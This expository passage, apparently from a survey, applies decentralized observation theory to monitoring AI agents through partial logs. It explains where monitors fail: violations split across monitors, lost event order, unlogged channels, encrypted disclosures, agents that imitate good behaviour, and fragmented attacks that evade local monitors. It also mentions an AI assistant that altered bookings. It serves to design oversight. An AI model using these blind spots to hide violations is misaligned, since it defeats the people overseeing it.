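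The *total variation distance* measures how much a view reveals. Let p(v) be the probability that a monitor has view v when the agent behaves well, and q(v) the probability when it misbehaves. For a set A of views, let p(A) and q(A) be the total probabilities of the views in A. The distance between p and q is the largest difference between p(A) and q(A) over all sets A. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no views in common. For R it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

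This distance limits every detector that uses the view. Call the share of violations that it flags its true-positive rate, and the share of permitted runs that it flags its false-positive rate. Then:

*If the total variation distance is at most ε, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most ε.*

The proof takes three steps. To keep the notation simple, suppose there are finitely many views.

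1. Let d(v) be the probability that the detector raises an alarm on view v. It lies between 0 and 1, and allowing values in between covers detectors that toss coins. The true-positive rate is the sum of d(v)q(v) over all views, and the false-positive rate is the sum of d(v)p(v). Their difference is the sum of d(v)[q(v) − p(v)].
2. A view with q(v) below p(v) contributes a negative amount or nothing, so leaving it out cannot reduce the sum. For the remaining views, replacing d(v) by 1 cannot reduce it either.
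3. What remains is q(A) − p(A), where A is the set of views that are more likely under misbehaviour. By the definition of total variation distance, this is at most ε.

Suppose that ε = 0.05 and the company tolerates false alarms on 1% of permitted runs. Then no detector with this view, whether a keyword filter or the strongest available language model, can catch more than 1% + 5% = 6% of violations. If one run in a thousand is a violation, among 100,000 runs the detector catches at most 6 of the 100 violations and raises 999 false alarms.

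The proof also shows that a detector achieves the largest possible difference if it raises an alarm exactly when the view is more likely under misbehaviour. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper about assessing the people who label data for language models, states the result as Le Cam's lemma. The rates of missed violations and false alarms must add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance, and comparing the two likelihoods achieves this minimum. With ε = 0.05, the two rates must add up to at least 95%. They can both be zero only if the distance is 1. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) likewise states that every test will sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially disjoint support, meaning that almost no view can arise under both.

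A monitor that raises an alarm only when it knows of a violation never raises a false one, because it knows of a violation only if no permitted trajectory fits its view. The views that give it this knowledge therefore have probability zero when the agent behaves well and, by the bound, total probability at most ε when the agent misbehaves. A monitor with ε = 0.05 can recognise at most one violation in twenty with certainty.

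For the bound to apply, the distance must cover everything the monitor takes into account. If a monitor reads many messages that each reveal little, the whole run may reveal much more, just as several monitors' weak evidence may add up. The value of ε also depends on how the agent misbehaves, because q does. A company can estimate the distance only for kinds of violation it has examples of, and an agent that tries to resemble a well-behaved one may leave less evidence than those examples suggest.

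### When partial views reveal nothing

The distance can be zero for every monitor even when their pooled views always show whether a run is a violation. In a simple example, two monitors each see a different one of two bits, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The run is permitted if the bits are equal and a violation if they differ. A violation is therefore a run whose bits have *parity* 1, meaning that their sum is odd, while a permitted run has parity 0. Permitted runs are equally likely to be 00 or 11, and violations are equally likely to be 01 or 10. In both cases each monitor's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its true-positive rate always equals its false-positive rate. The distance is therefore 0 for each monitor, but 1 for the two bits together.

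The Ash and Birch example, in which the message's recipient must match the customer file, has this structure. If the two customers are equally likely to appear in each log whether or not the agent follows the rule, neither log alone contains evidence of a mismatch. The same can happen with any rule that requires two records to agree.

Real violations will often be less evenly balanced. If Ash's file is involved in 80% of violations but only half of permitted runs, R's distance is 0.3, and R can tell violations from permitted runs better than chance. So how much a monitor can detect by itself depends partly on incidental patterns in how the agent breaks the rule.

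The parity construction works for any number of monitors. Each of n monitors sees one bit, and the bits are random except that their sum is even in permitted runs and odd in violations. Pooling the views of any n − 1 monitors gives no information about whether a run is a violation. Whatever those bits are, one value of the missing bit makes the sum even and the other makes it odd, so every pattern of n − 1 bits is equally likely in permitted runs and in violations.

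Cryptographers build systems with this property on purpose. In *Bounded Indistinguishability and the Complexity of Recovering Secrets*, Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues (2016) point out that the same two distributions form a *secret-sharing scheme*. To share one secret bit among n people, a dealer gives each person a random bit, chosen so that the parity of all n bits is the secret. All n people together can recover the secret, but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

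The number of people needed can also be smaller than n. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them determine it, while any k − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. For k = 2, the dealer picks a random straight line whose height at 0 is the secret and gives person i the line's height at i. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but through a single point there is exactly one line for each possible value of the secret.

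For example, if the secret is 3 and the line is 3 + 2x, the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 7 and 9. The scheme uses remainders after division by a prime, here 5, so the three pieces are 0, 2 and 4. Someone who has only the first piece knows that the line passes through 0 at x = 1, but the secret could still be any number from 0 to 4, because each fits a line with a different slope. A secret of 0 fits slope 0, for instance, and a secret of 1 fits slope 4. Someone who also has the second piece can work out that the slope is 2 − 0 = 2. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 then gives 0 − 2 = −2, which leaves remainder 3, the secret. For larger k, Shamir replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1.

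If three monitors held these pieces, and a violation meant that the secret had a certain value, any two could together determine whether there was a violation, but each alone would have no evidence. Such schemes exist for every k up to n, so adding monitors to a team cannot in general guarantee that one of them will see something suspicious. Experiments with AI agents have come close to this extreme. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, found that detection from single fragments of an attack could fall to chance level, while a view across the fragments recovered the signal.

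## Misbehaviour that stays hidden even when all views are pooled

Under parity rules and secret-sharing schemes, no monitor can tell from its own view whether the agent misbehaved, but anyone who holds all the views can. For some other rules, even all the views together are not enough. *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (Tripakis, 2001) introduced *joint observability*, the condition under which pooling the views always gives the answer, and proved that no algorithm can test for it in general.

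### Joint observability

While the agent works, each monitor records its view without contacting the others. Afterwards, every monitor sends its full record to a coordinator, who knows which trajectories are possible and has unlimited time to decide whether the run was good or bad. Joint observability means that the coordinator can always decide correctly. Formally, there is a function f such that:

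For every t in T, f(P_1(t), ..., P_n(t)) = "good" exactly when t is good.

In other words, the monitors always have distributed knowledge of whether there was a violation. Tripakis, in *Distributed Observation Problems*, gives an equivalent criterion:

*Joint observability fails exactly when there are a good trajectory t and a bad trajectory u with P_i(t) = P_i(u) for every monitor i.*

The proof has two halves:

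1. Suppose there is such a pair. Then f receives the same input after t as after u, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.
2. Suppose there is no such pair. Let the coordinator answer "good" if at least one good trajectory fits all the views, and "bad" otherwise. After a good run, the run itself fits, so the answer is right. After a bad run, no good trajectory fits, because it would form a pair with the bad one, so the answer is right again.

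If the monitors can't identify a bad run even after pooling their views, some single good trajectory looks the same as that run to every one of them. This is a stronger condition than no monitor being able to identify the run alone, since each monitor may then be confusing it with a different good trajectory.

Tripakis also shows that if the coordinator can always judge each of two rules, it can judge any combination of them formed with "and", "or" and "not". A company with many rules can therefore test them one at a time.

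### Lost order

The running example has so far ignored the order of events. Suppose the company now requires approval to be recorded before the message is sent. "Read, approve, send" is then permitted, but "read, send, approve" is a violation because the approval came too late.

In both runs, R's log contains one file read, S's log contains one message and A's log contains one approval. The coordinator has a record of every event but still cannot tell whether the approval came first. Tripakis uses a simpler version of this example, in which the possible runs are ab and ba, and one monitor sees only a while the other sees only b.

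How the company keeps its logs determines whether the order survives:

| Logging arrangement | Read, approve, send | Read, send, approve | Can the coordinator tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logs | R: read; A: approve; S: send | R: read; A: approve; S: send | no |
| Each log numbers its own entries | R: read 1; A: approve 1; S: send 1 | R: read 1; A: approve 1; S: send 1 | no |
| All logs share one counter | R: read 1; A: approve 2; S: send 3 | R: read 1; A: approve 3; S: send 2 | yes |
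| One monitor sees approvals and messages | approve, send | send, approve | yes |

Timestamps work like a shared counter if the clocks agree closely enough. If two clocks can differ by up to two seconds, the order of two events is clear only when their timestamps are more than two seconds apart, and software can easily send a message and log an approval within that time. A shared counter avoids this problem, but each logging system has to get a number for every event as it happens. Tripakis notes that giving local monitors synchronised clocks or a way to communicate is often impractical. The gym and the provider of the AI assistant that altered its bookings, for instance, probably had no reason to share a counter.

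The last arrangement in the table needs neither clocks nor a counter. The monitor that sees both kinds of event does not have to read the message or the approval, only to record that each occurred. A lemma in Tripakis's paper shows exactly how much order such overlaps preserve:

*If every event is visible to some monitor, two trajectories give all the monitors the same views exactly when repeated swaps of neighbouring events that no monitor sees together turn one trajectory into the other.*

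Suppose one monitor sees reads and approvals, another sees approvals and messages, and a third sees reads and messages. For every pair of event types, some monitor sees both, so swapping two events of different types would change at least one log. The pooled views therefore determine the whole order, even though no monitor sees all three types. The drawback is that every event appears in two logs.

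### Events that nobody sees

Pooling also fails if the event that makes a run bad isn't recorded in any log. Suppose the agent can upload files through a browser extension that no monitor covers. Each monitor's view is then the same for the run "read" as for the run "read, upload". More accurate clocks do not help, because the upload has no log entry to timestamp. Unless some later event always reveals the upload, the company has to monitor the extension or disable it.

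To find out which problem it has, the company can imagine a single observer who sees, in the true order, every event that any monitor sees. If this observer could not always tell good runs from bad ones, some relevant event is invisible to every monitor. If the observer could always tell but the coordinator cannot, the logs have lost the order of events, and a shared counter would fix this. Either problem can arise even when all the logs are accurate and every report arrives.

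### Why no algorithm can test every system

With one monitor, joint observability is the same condition as "at least one can tell", so the algorithm from the previous section can check it for any finite-state system.

With two monitors, an algorithm for joint observability has to look for a good run and a bad run that look the same to both monitors. It cannot check each monitor's view separately, because the bad run might match one good run in the first view and a different good run in the second. Tripakis proved that this problem is *undecidable* for two or more monitors, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every finite-state system. "At least one can tell" avoids this difficulty because each look-alike has to match only one monitor's view.

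The original proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Post correspondence problem* lists it as one of three basic undecidable problems, alongside the halting problem and Hilbert's tenth. Each tile in a finite list has a word on its top half and a word on its bottom half, and any tile can be repeated. The task is to decide whether one or more tiles can be laid in a row so that the top and the bottom spell the same text.

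For example, let tile 1 have x on top and xy below, and let tile 2 have yx on top and x below. Tile 1 followed by tile 2 spells xyx both on top and below, so this list has a solution. For some lists people can find a solution or prove there is none, but no algorithm can do so for every list.

Tripakis later gave a second proof through *rational relations*, which are sets of pairs of words that a finite automaton can generate. Applied to tiles, its construction works as follows:

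1. Take any list of tiles. If some tile has the same word on both halves, that tile alone is a solution, so assume there is none.
2. Build a system whose good runs lay one or more tiles, and for each tile output its number followed by the letters of its top word. The bad runs do the same with the bottom words. Finite automata can generate both sets of runs.
3. Let one monitor see only the numbers and the other only the letters.
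4. A good run and a bad run then look the same to both monitors exactly when they use the same tiles in the same order and the top text equals the bottom text. Such a pair of runs is a solution to the tile problem.

An algorithm that could always decide joint observability would therefore also solve Post's problem, which no algorithm can do. For the two tiles above, the good run is 1x2yx and the bad run is 1xy2x. In both runs, one monitor sees 12 and the other sees xyx. The runs differ only in whether 2 comes before or after y, and the coordinator can't tell them apart because the pooled views don't preserve that order.

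These runs count only once they are complete. A company may instead want to judge an agent at any moment. Every beginning of a possible run is then also a possible run, and every beginning of a good run is also a good run. Tripakis reports in *Decentralized Observation Problems* that the question is still undecidable for three or more monitors under this condition, but leaves open whether it is decidable for two.

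#### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem shows that no single method works for every system, but analysts can still answer the question for particular systems. In the earlier example of approvals and executions, runs can be arbitrarily long, yet a short argument about counts proves that the two monitors can always tell whether the agent misbehaved by pooling their views.

A computer can in principle always detect that a system is not jointly observable by listing pairs of runs, shortest first, until it finds a good run and a bad run with the same views. If no such pair exists, the search never ends, and no general formula can determine when it is safe to stop. Miao, Komenda and colleagues, in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, find the same asymmetry in a related problem about two partial views of one system. That problem is undecidable in general, even with only five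 types of event, but an algorithm can always check a single candidate counterexample.

Limiting the length of runs also makes the question decidable for any system, because there are then only finitely many runs to compare, as Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2017) point out in *Decentralized Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Synchronizations*. Operators can impose such a limit by giving an agent a maximum number of steps. But with ten types of event, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 events, so comparing them one by one is practical only for very short runs or very restricted agents.

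### Systems that an algorithm can check

#### Behaviour without a fixed order

One decidable case is a system in which, whenever no single monitor sees both of two neighbouring events in a possible run, swapping them gives another possible run. Tripakis calls such a set of runs *trace-closed*. This holds, for example, if each component of the system has its own monitor and the components run independently except for the events they share. It fails if the agent always waits for an approval before sending and no monitor sees both events, because "approve, send" is then possible but "send, approve" is not.

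For trace-closed systems, Tripakis proves that joint observability holds exactly when two conditions are met:

- No swap of neighbouring events that no monitor sees together turns a good run into a bad one.
- A single observer who saw everything that any monitor sees, in order, could always tell good runs from bad ones.

A finite-state algorithm can check both conditions. To see why single swaps are enough, suppose every event is visible to some monitor and a good run looks the same as a bad one. By the lemma above, a chain of swaps leads from one to the other. In a trace-closed system, every step in the chain is a possible run, so some single swap must turn a good run into a bad one. In a system that is not trace-closed, the chain can pass through impossible sequences, and the only possible good and bad runs that look the same may be many swaps apart.

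Tripakis describes how to carry out the swap check using the smallest automaton that accepts the good runs. For each state and each pair of events that no monitor sees together, the check tests whether both orders lead to the same state. With 100 states and ten such pairs, this takes 1,000 comparisons.

If, in addition, no two monitors see the same event, each monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the run. Overlapping views preserve order, but they can make the memory needed grow without limit. In one of Tripakis's examples, two monitors both see a recurring signal, and each also sees some steps that the other does not. The rule requires an odd total number of steps between consecutive signals. Each monitor must therefore remember whether it counted an odd or even number of steps in every interval, and the number of intervals is unlimited.

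#### Regular reports during the run

The other main decidable case differs in when the monitors report. In Giua and colleagues' model, the coordinator collects new log entries from all the monitors during the run, with at most q events between collections. The order of events within a batch may be lost, but the coordinator knows the order of the batches.

*On Decentralized Observability of Discrete Event Systems*, by Cabasino, Giua and colleagues, contains an example that adapts easily to approvals. Every message must come directly after an approval, and one monitor sees only approvals while the other sees only messages. If the coordinator collects their reports after every event, it can reconstruct the entire run. If it collects them after every second event, "approve, send" and the forbidden "send, approve" produce the same first batch. More frequent reports can therefore recover the order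 of events, but not an event that neither monitor sees.

Giua and colleagues prove that, for any fixed q, an algorithm can decide whether a finite-state system is observable in this way, provided that each event is visible to at least one monitor. After each collection, the algorithm lists the states the system could be in. There are finitely many such lists, so it can check whether any that arise contain both good and bad states. The amount of computation grows with 2^p · m^q, where p is the number of states and m is the number of event types. For ten states, five event types and q = 4, this product is 640,000.

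Checking each batch separately is not enough. In another of Giua and colleagues' examples, three monitors see a, b and c respectively, and the coordinator collects their reports after every two events. The run ba followed by cb is permitted, but ab followed by bc is a violation. After the first batch, the coordinator knows that nothing has gone wrong so far but does not know whether ab or ba occurred. After the second, it cannot tell the violation from the permitted run. If it had known the order of events in the first batch, it could have judged the second correctly.

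The coordinator can also collect reports more often at critical moments. Giua and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses these moments so that the coordinator recognises each violation as soon as it occurs. In their example, the earliest possible violation comes at the fifth event, and the coordinator can recognise it by collecting reports after the first, second and fifth events. The method assumes that the coordinator always knows how many events have occurred. A harness could count an agent's tool calls, but it would also have to be notified of events elsewhere, such as entries in the approvals register.

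Other arrangements that keep the monitors in step have similar effects. Tripakis reports that the problem becomes decidable if observers can communicate during the run over a network that delivers every message in order and within a fixed delay. In Miao and colleagues' problem, an algorithm exists if every loop in the system includes an event that appears in both views. The two records can then be aligned at those events.

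### Judging, diagnosing and preventing

The same limits apply to teams that must diagnose faults or block forbidden actions, because Ritsuka and Rudie show how to translate between each of these tasks and sorting finished runs. The previous section described the translation for diagnosis. Blocking forbidden actions is called *control*, and it is the task of Ricker and Rudie's supervisors.

A control problem becomes a set of sorting problems, one for each event that the supervisors can block, such as sending a message. The runs to sort are the permitted runs after which the agent could attempt that event. A run is good if the event would be legal next and bad if it would not. The supervisors can control the system exactly when they can sort these runs correctly for every such event. A sorting problem becomes a control problem if we add a special event to the end of every finished run and require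 the supervisors to allow it after good runs and block it after bad ones, because they have to sort the finished runs to do this.

Control is therefore also undecidable when the *fusion rule*, which turns the supervisors' outputs into one decision, is unrestricted. Sengupta and Tripakis (2002) had already proved the corresponding result for diagnosis in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable*. *New Results for Joint Diagnosability of Self-observed Distributed Discrete Event Systems* proves that diagnosis is also undecidable for components that keep their observations private, if the events by which they communicate are unobservable. Restricting how the team combines its outputs can make the question decidable again. This is why an algorithm can check whether one monitor will always recognise a fault alone, and Ritsuka and Rudie note that some standard fusion rules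 also make control decidable.

The equivalence is between the three classes of problem, so preventing a particular violation can still be easier than recognising it afterwards. The rule that approval must come before the message is an example. If the harness pauses when the agent tries to send and the coordinator collects the views at that moment, the coordinator can check A's log for an approval before releasing the message. If the coordinator waits until the run is over, both logs have an entry and it cannot tell which came first. Pausing the agent only works if the reports reach the coordinator quickly enough and the agent has no other way to send the message.

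### Agents that have no finite-state model

The criterion for joint observability does not depend on having a finite automaton that captures what the agent will do, which nobody can write down for a language model. Its proof works for any set of trajectories, and Giua and colleagues state the definition for systems that no finite automaton can describe. To show that pooling can fail, one needs only a good run and a bad run that the agent could produce and that leave the same records.

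Encryption makes such a pair easy to construct. Suppose the agent reads a public price list and a customer file, encrypts a passage from one of them in a step that nobody logs, and sends the result. Under some ciphers, the same encrypted text could come from either passage, depending on the key, so the records can be identical whether or not the agent disclosed customer data.

The undecidability result also holds for models rich enough to describe AI agents. Such a class of models would presumably include finite automata as simple cases, so any algorithm for the whole class would have to solve those cases too.

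The objection has more force against the algorithms, because most of them need to know which runs are possible. The swap check can be used without this knowledge. Tripakis notes that if there is no model of the system, T can contain every sequence of events. This set is trace-closed, so the swap check applies, and only the rule needs a finite automaton. If the rule passes the check, the coordinator can judge every run of any agent, because removing possible runs cannot create new look-alikes. If the rule fails, the look-alikes may be sequences that the actual agent would never produce.

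The rule about customer files is simple enough to test this way. An automaton for it must track whether the agent has read a customer file, whether an approval is on record, and whether a message has gone out without approval. With separate logs, the rule fails the test, because swapping "approve" and "send" can change whether a message went out without approval. Suppose the company adds a monitor that sees both approvals and messages. The remaining swaps involve a file read and either an approval or a message, and none of them changes what the automaton tracks. The rule then passes without any assumption about how the agent behaves, provided that at least one monitor sees each read, approval and outgoing message.

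This guarantee depends on the monitors labelling events correctly. It may be simple to record that a message has left the company, but a rule against disclosing confidential information requires somebody to decide which messages disclose it. The automaton receives only the label, so if a monitor marks a paraphrase of a customer file as harmless, the coordinator will judge the run by the wrong sequence of events.

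## Combining short verdicts instead of full evidence

A coordinator who receives every log has everything the monitors saw, but must also store and read it all, including customer files. Monitors could instead read their own logs and send only verdicts, which a fusion rule turns into a decision. How much of their pooled knowledge is preserved depends on that rule. In the running example, one rule never raises an alarm and another is right in every run.

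### Two rules for the same verdicts

Suppose R, S and A each report "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and report a definite verdict only when they know it. The coordinator could follow either of these rules:

- *Alarm if anyone knows*: raise an alarm if at least one monitor reports "violation".
- *Alarm unless cleared*: raise an alarm unless at least one monitor reports "no violation".

*Alarm if anyone knows* never raises an alarm, because a monitor reports "violation" only when it knows of one, and no single monitor can recognise run 110, the only violation.

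*Alarm unless cleared* is always right, for two reasons:

1. In run 110, the actual run is a violation that fits every monitor's view. No monitor can report "no violation", so the coordinator raises the alarm.
2. Every other run differs from 110 in at least one digit. The monitor that sees this digit knows that the run is not 110, the only violation, and reports "no violation". The coordinator raises no alarm.

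Since no monitor reports "violation", each needs only one bit to report whether it can clear the run, and the coordinator needs three bits in all. In the example, each view is already a single bit, so this saves nothing. In practice, R would reduce a file log with thousands of entries to one bit.

The coordinator can draw a conclusion from three reports of "unknown" because each monitor would have cleared the run if it could. R's "unknown" rules out the four runs without a file read, S's rules out those without a message, and A's rules out those with an approval, which leaves only 110. But in the Ash and Birch example, both monitors report "unknown" in every run, so their reports don't rule out any runs.

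*Alarm if anyone knows* is always right exactly when, for each bad run, at least one monitor can tell that it is bad. *Alarm unless cleared* is always right exactly when, for each good run, at least one monitor can tell that it is good. The condition that at least one monitor can always tell requires both, which is more than a coordinator with a suitable default needs.

Ricker and Rudie noticed this when they first tried to state what supervisors must know. In one of their examples, one supervisor sees only the event α and must block α after seeing one. The other sees only β and must block α after seeing two βs. At the start α is legal, but neither supervisor knows that, because each must allow for events it cannot see. They still control the system correctly, since α goes ahead unless one of them blocks it.

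### Where the rules come from

Engineers developed both rules for supervisors that block events. *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Bisimulation Equivalence* (2011) traces the first to Rudie and Wonham in 1992. In their *conjunctive* architecture, an event may happen only if every supervisor permits it, and a supervisor permits any event it does not know to be illegal. In the *disjunctive* architecture, which Yoo and Lafortune added in 2002, one supervisor's permission is enough, but a supervisor permits only events it knows to be legal. Blocking an event corresponds to raising an alarm, so the conjunctive architecture matches *alarm if anyone knows* and the disjunctive one matches *alarm unless cleared*.

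Neither rule is stronger in general. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Discrete Event Systems using Unconditional and Conditional Decisions* (Wang, Yoo and Lafortune, 2005) proves this for fault diagnosis with two systems like those described earlier. In one, at least one monitor recognises each fault but no monitor can confirm a clean run, and in the other the reverse holds. A company with several rules for its agent can choose the default separately for each, and the paper also shows that this works in some cases where neither default works for all the rules.

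*Alarm unless cleared* needs some care while the agent is still working, because a clearance usually covers only the past. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a system emits *a* at every step until a hidden fault, then one more *a*, and then only *b*. An observer who has seen ten *a*'s knows that no fault occurred before the ninth, but not whether one has occurred since. A coordinator that required clearance up to the present would raise an alarm at every step. The coordinator should instead check whether the run was clean some fixed number of events ago.

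Designers can use a test much like Zhang's for co-diagnosability to check in advance whether either rule will work. The version by Wang and colleagues requires at most 160,000 combined states for a system with ten states and three monitors.

### Alarms that stand if no one objects

Both rules fail for some systems. Suppose an agent works for a finance department and a legal department. In each run, it opens a finance document, a legal document or neither. A finance document requires a sign-off from legal, and a legal document requires one from finance. Nobody signs off unless the agent has opened a document. Each department's monitor sees only that department's documents and sign-offs.

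| Run | Finance monitor sees | Legal monitor sees | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing opened | nothing | nothing | yes |
| Finance document, signed off | opening | sign-off | yes |
| Finance document, not signed off | opening | nothing | **no** |
| Legal document, signed off | sign-off | opening | yes |
| Legal document, not signed off | nothing | opening | **no** |

*Alarm if anyone knows* misses both violations. If the agent opens a finance document without a sign-off, the finance monitor cannot rule out that legal gave one, and the legal monitor cannot rule out that the agent opened nothing. *Alarm unless cleared* raises a false alarm when the agent opens nothing, because neither monitor can rule out a violation in the other department.

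This example adapts one from Wang and colleagues, who solve it with a *conditional decision*, which Yoo and Lafortune had introduced for supervisors. A monitor that sees an opening reports "violation, if no one objects". A monitor that sees a sign-off reports "no violation", which overrides the conditional report. A monitor that sees nothing reports nothing, and if neither monitor reports, there is no alarm. The coordinator then decides all five runs correctly.

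The finance monitor can make this report because of what it knows about the legal monitor. After an opening, only one permitted run fits what the finance monitor has seen, and in that run the legal monitor has seen the sign-off and will object. The finance monitor therefore knows that if there is no violation, the legal monitor knows there is none, written K_F(no violation → K_L(no violation)). *Do What You Know* (Ean and Rudie, 2021) describes such a report as a bet that another supervisor will correct it if it is wrong.

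In general, conditional alarms with a default of no alarm work if, in every bad run, some monitor knows that *if the run is good, another monitor knows it is good*. The proof is short:

1. In a bad run, that monitor raises a conditional alarm. Nobody can object, since nobody can know that a bad run is good. The alarm stands.
2. In a good run, a monitor may also raise a conditional alarm, but only if its view guarantees that another monitor will know the run is good. That monitor objects, and the alarm falls.

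With more than two monitors, it matters whether the objection must always come from the same one. In run 110, the permitted runs that R considers possible are 100, 101 and 111. S would object in 100 and 101, and A would object in 101 and 111. Neither would object in all three, but at least one would object in each. The same is true from S's and A's positions. A condition that requires R to name one colleague in advance therefore fails in the running example, while one that lets the colleague vary from run to run succeeds. Ean and Rudie point out this difference when they extend Ricker and Rudie's later work on conditional decisions from two supervisors to any number.

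Ean and Rudie's supervisors choose among five reports: on, off, weak on, weak off and abstain. The firm reports, on and off, override the weak ones, and the weak ones override the default, which the designer sets separately for each event. Each report corresponds to a statement about what the supervisor knows, so if the scheme fails, the designer can see what knowledge is missing. "Abstain" replaced an earlier label, "don't know", because a supervisor may abstain when it knows that others will decide correctly whatever the facts are.

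*Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems*, by Khoumsi and Chakib, describes two more elaborate architectures, one that attaches levels of ambiguity to local decisions and another that runs several architectures in parallel. But Wang and colleagues prove that a single observer with all the sensors can diagnose every fault that their conditional decisions can, and some that those decisions cannot.

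The earlier example of approvals and executions shows how much information such verdicts can lose. The two counts together are enough to judge every run, but neither monitor can judge any run except the empty one from its own count, or rely on the other monitor to do so.

| What the coordinator uses | Always right exactly when | Running example | Two departments | Approvals and executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
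| Alarm if anyone knows | some monitor recognises each bad run | no | no | no |
| Alarm unless cleared | some monitor recognises each good run | yes | no | no |
| Conditional alarms, default no alarm | in each bad run, some monitor knows that another would recognise the run if it were good | yes | yes | no |
| Full views | no good run and bad run look the same to every monitor | yes | yes | yes |

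### Monitors that are only probably right

All of these rules assume that a definite verdict is never wrong. But a verdict can be wrong when it comes from a monitor that scores how suspicious a log looks. Engineers study teams of such monitors under the name *decentralised detection*. The standard survey, Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* (1993), credits Tenney and Sandell with the first analysis, in 1981. Several sensors each observe something and send one of a few possible messages to a fusion centre, which decides which hypothesis is true. Here the sensors are monitors, the fusion centre is the coordinator, and the hypotheses are "good run" and "bad run".

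#### Why each monitor needs a threshold

As before, let p(v) be the probability that a monitor has view v in a good run, and q(v) the probability in a bad run. The *likelihood ratio* L(v) = q(v)/p(v) measures how strongly the view indicates a violation. Suppose the views are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether a run is good or bad, one monitor's view doesn't help us predict another's. Then a monitor that can send only one bit should report "suspicious" when L(v) exceeds some threshold.

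We derive the threshold by holding the coordinator's rule and the other monitors' behaviour fixed. Let π be the share of runs that are violations. The company wants as few wrong decisions as possible.

1. Let g be the probability, in a good run, that this monitor's report of "suspicious" makes the difference between no alarm and a false one. Let b be the probability, in a bad run, that it makes the difference between a miss and a catch. Because the views are conditionally independent, neither number depends on v.
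2. Given v, reporting "suspicious" reduces the expected number of errors when π · q(v) · b is greater than (1 − π) · p(v) · g.
3. If b is positive, this is the same as L(v) > (1 − π)g / (πb).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It contains g and b, which depend on the coordinator's rule and the other monitors' thresholds, so nobody can set one monitor's threshold well in isolation. Suppose two independent monitors are allowed a combined false alarm rate of 1% on good runs. Each can flag about 0.5% of good runs if either monitor can trigger the alarm, or 10% if the alarm requires both.

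A natural procedure is to improve one monitor's rule at a time while holding the rest fixed. According to Tsitsiklis, this works well in practice, and the error never rises from one step to the next, but the procedure can stop before it finds the best combination of rules. Suppose a monitor always sends the same report, so the coordinator ignores it. Changing either one's rule alone wouldn't help, because the current report is uninformative and the coordinator would ignore a better one, so both rules would have to change at once.

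#### Identical monitors with different thresholds

Identical monitors sometimes do better with different thresholds. Tenney and Sandell found an example in which two sensors each have to name the true hypothesis. The loss is 1 if one answer is wrong and k if both are wrong, where k is greater than 2. If k is very large, the sensors should make sure that their answers differ. For instance, let k = 100, let half of the runs be violations, and let each of two monitors independently see a sign that is correct 80% of the time. If both follow their signs, the expected loss is 0.32 + 4 = 4.32. If one always answers "violation" and the other always answers "no violation", exactly one is wrong every time and the loss is 1.

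Tsitsiklis considers that cost function somewhat artificial, but the effect also occurs when the only aim is to make few errors. Suppose half of all runs are bad, and a monitor's log can look quiet, odd or alarming. In good runs, a log looks quiet 80% of the time, odd 20% of the time and never alarming. In bad runs, the three are equally likely. Two identical monitors have separate logs, which are independent given whether the run is good or bad. Each monitor can be strict and flag only alarming logs, or lenient and flag odd ones too. Each sends one bit to a coordinator, which raises an alarm if either monitor flags the run.

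| Monitors | Bad runs missed | Good runs flagged | All runs decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 44.4% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Both lenient | 11.1% | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| One strict, one lenient | 22.2% | 20.0% | 21.1% |
| Coordinator sees both logs | 33.3% | 4.0% | 18.7% |

One strict and one lenient monitor do better than two of either kind. The last row gives the best result possible with both logs, and one-bit reports fall at least 2.4 percentage points short of it here. Letting each monitor choose from three reports would close this gap, because the coordinator would know how each log looked.

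The lenient monitor would be a poor judge by itself, since it flags a fifth of good runs. Tsitsiklis warns against treating the messages in such a scheme as tentative local decisions, because the messages most useful to the coordinator may be very inaccurate when read that way. A company that assessed each monitor's reports separately might therefore tune its monitors in a way that makes the team worse.

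Identical thresholds are often good enough. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, prove that identical thresholds are optimal for two sensors with independent, normally distributed observations. For large teams of identical, conditionally independent sensors, Tsitsiklis shows that error falls at the same exponential rate with a shared threshold as with the best mixture of thresholds. Sharing a threshold also makes the team much easier to design. If each log can take 20 forms, a one-bit monitor has 21 possible thresholds. Ten monitors then have about 17 trillion possible combinations of thresholds, compared with 21 if they all share one.

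Letting each monitor report one of a few more values than a single bit allows recovers much of the lost accuracy. Tsitsiklis cites numerical work in which four or five possible messages per sensor sometimes brought the error very close to that of a centre with all the data. The next section covers the minimum number of bits the monitors must send.

The error rate also depends on the route the messages take. Suppose each monitor in a chain passes one bit to the next, which combines it with its own view, and the last monitor decides. If the evidence in any one view can only be so strong, the last monitor's error rate stays above some positive level however long the chain becomes. If all the monitors instead report directly to a coordinator, the error rate falls exponentially with the number of monitors.

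#### Dependent views

Monitors that watch the same agent rarely have conditionally independent views. For example, an unusual but permitted task may lead the agent to read strange files and send strange messages in the same run, making both logs look suspicious.

Dependence can make thresholds a bad choice. Tsitsiklis gives an extreme case in which two sensors see the same value, from 1 to 4, and each can send one bit. Higher values are stronger evidence. If both sensors use thresholds, the coordinator can distinguish at most three groups of values. If one reports whether the value is 1 or 2 and the other reports whether it is 1 or 3, the coordinator can work out the value exactly. The second report makes no sense as a measure of suspicion, but it separates the values that the first groups together.

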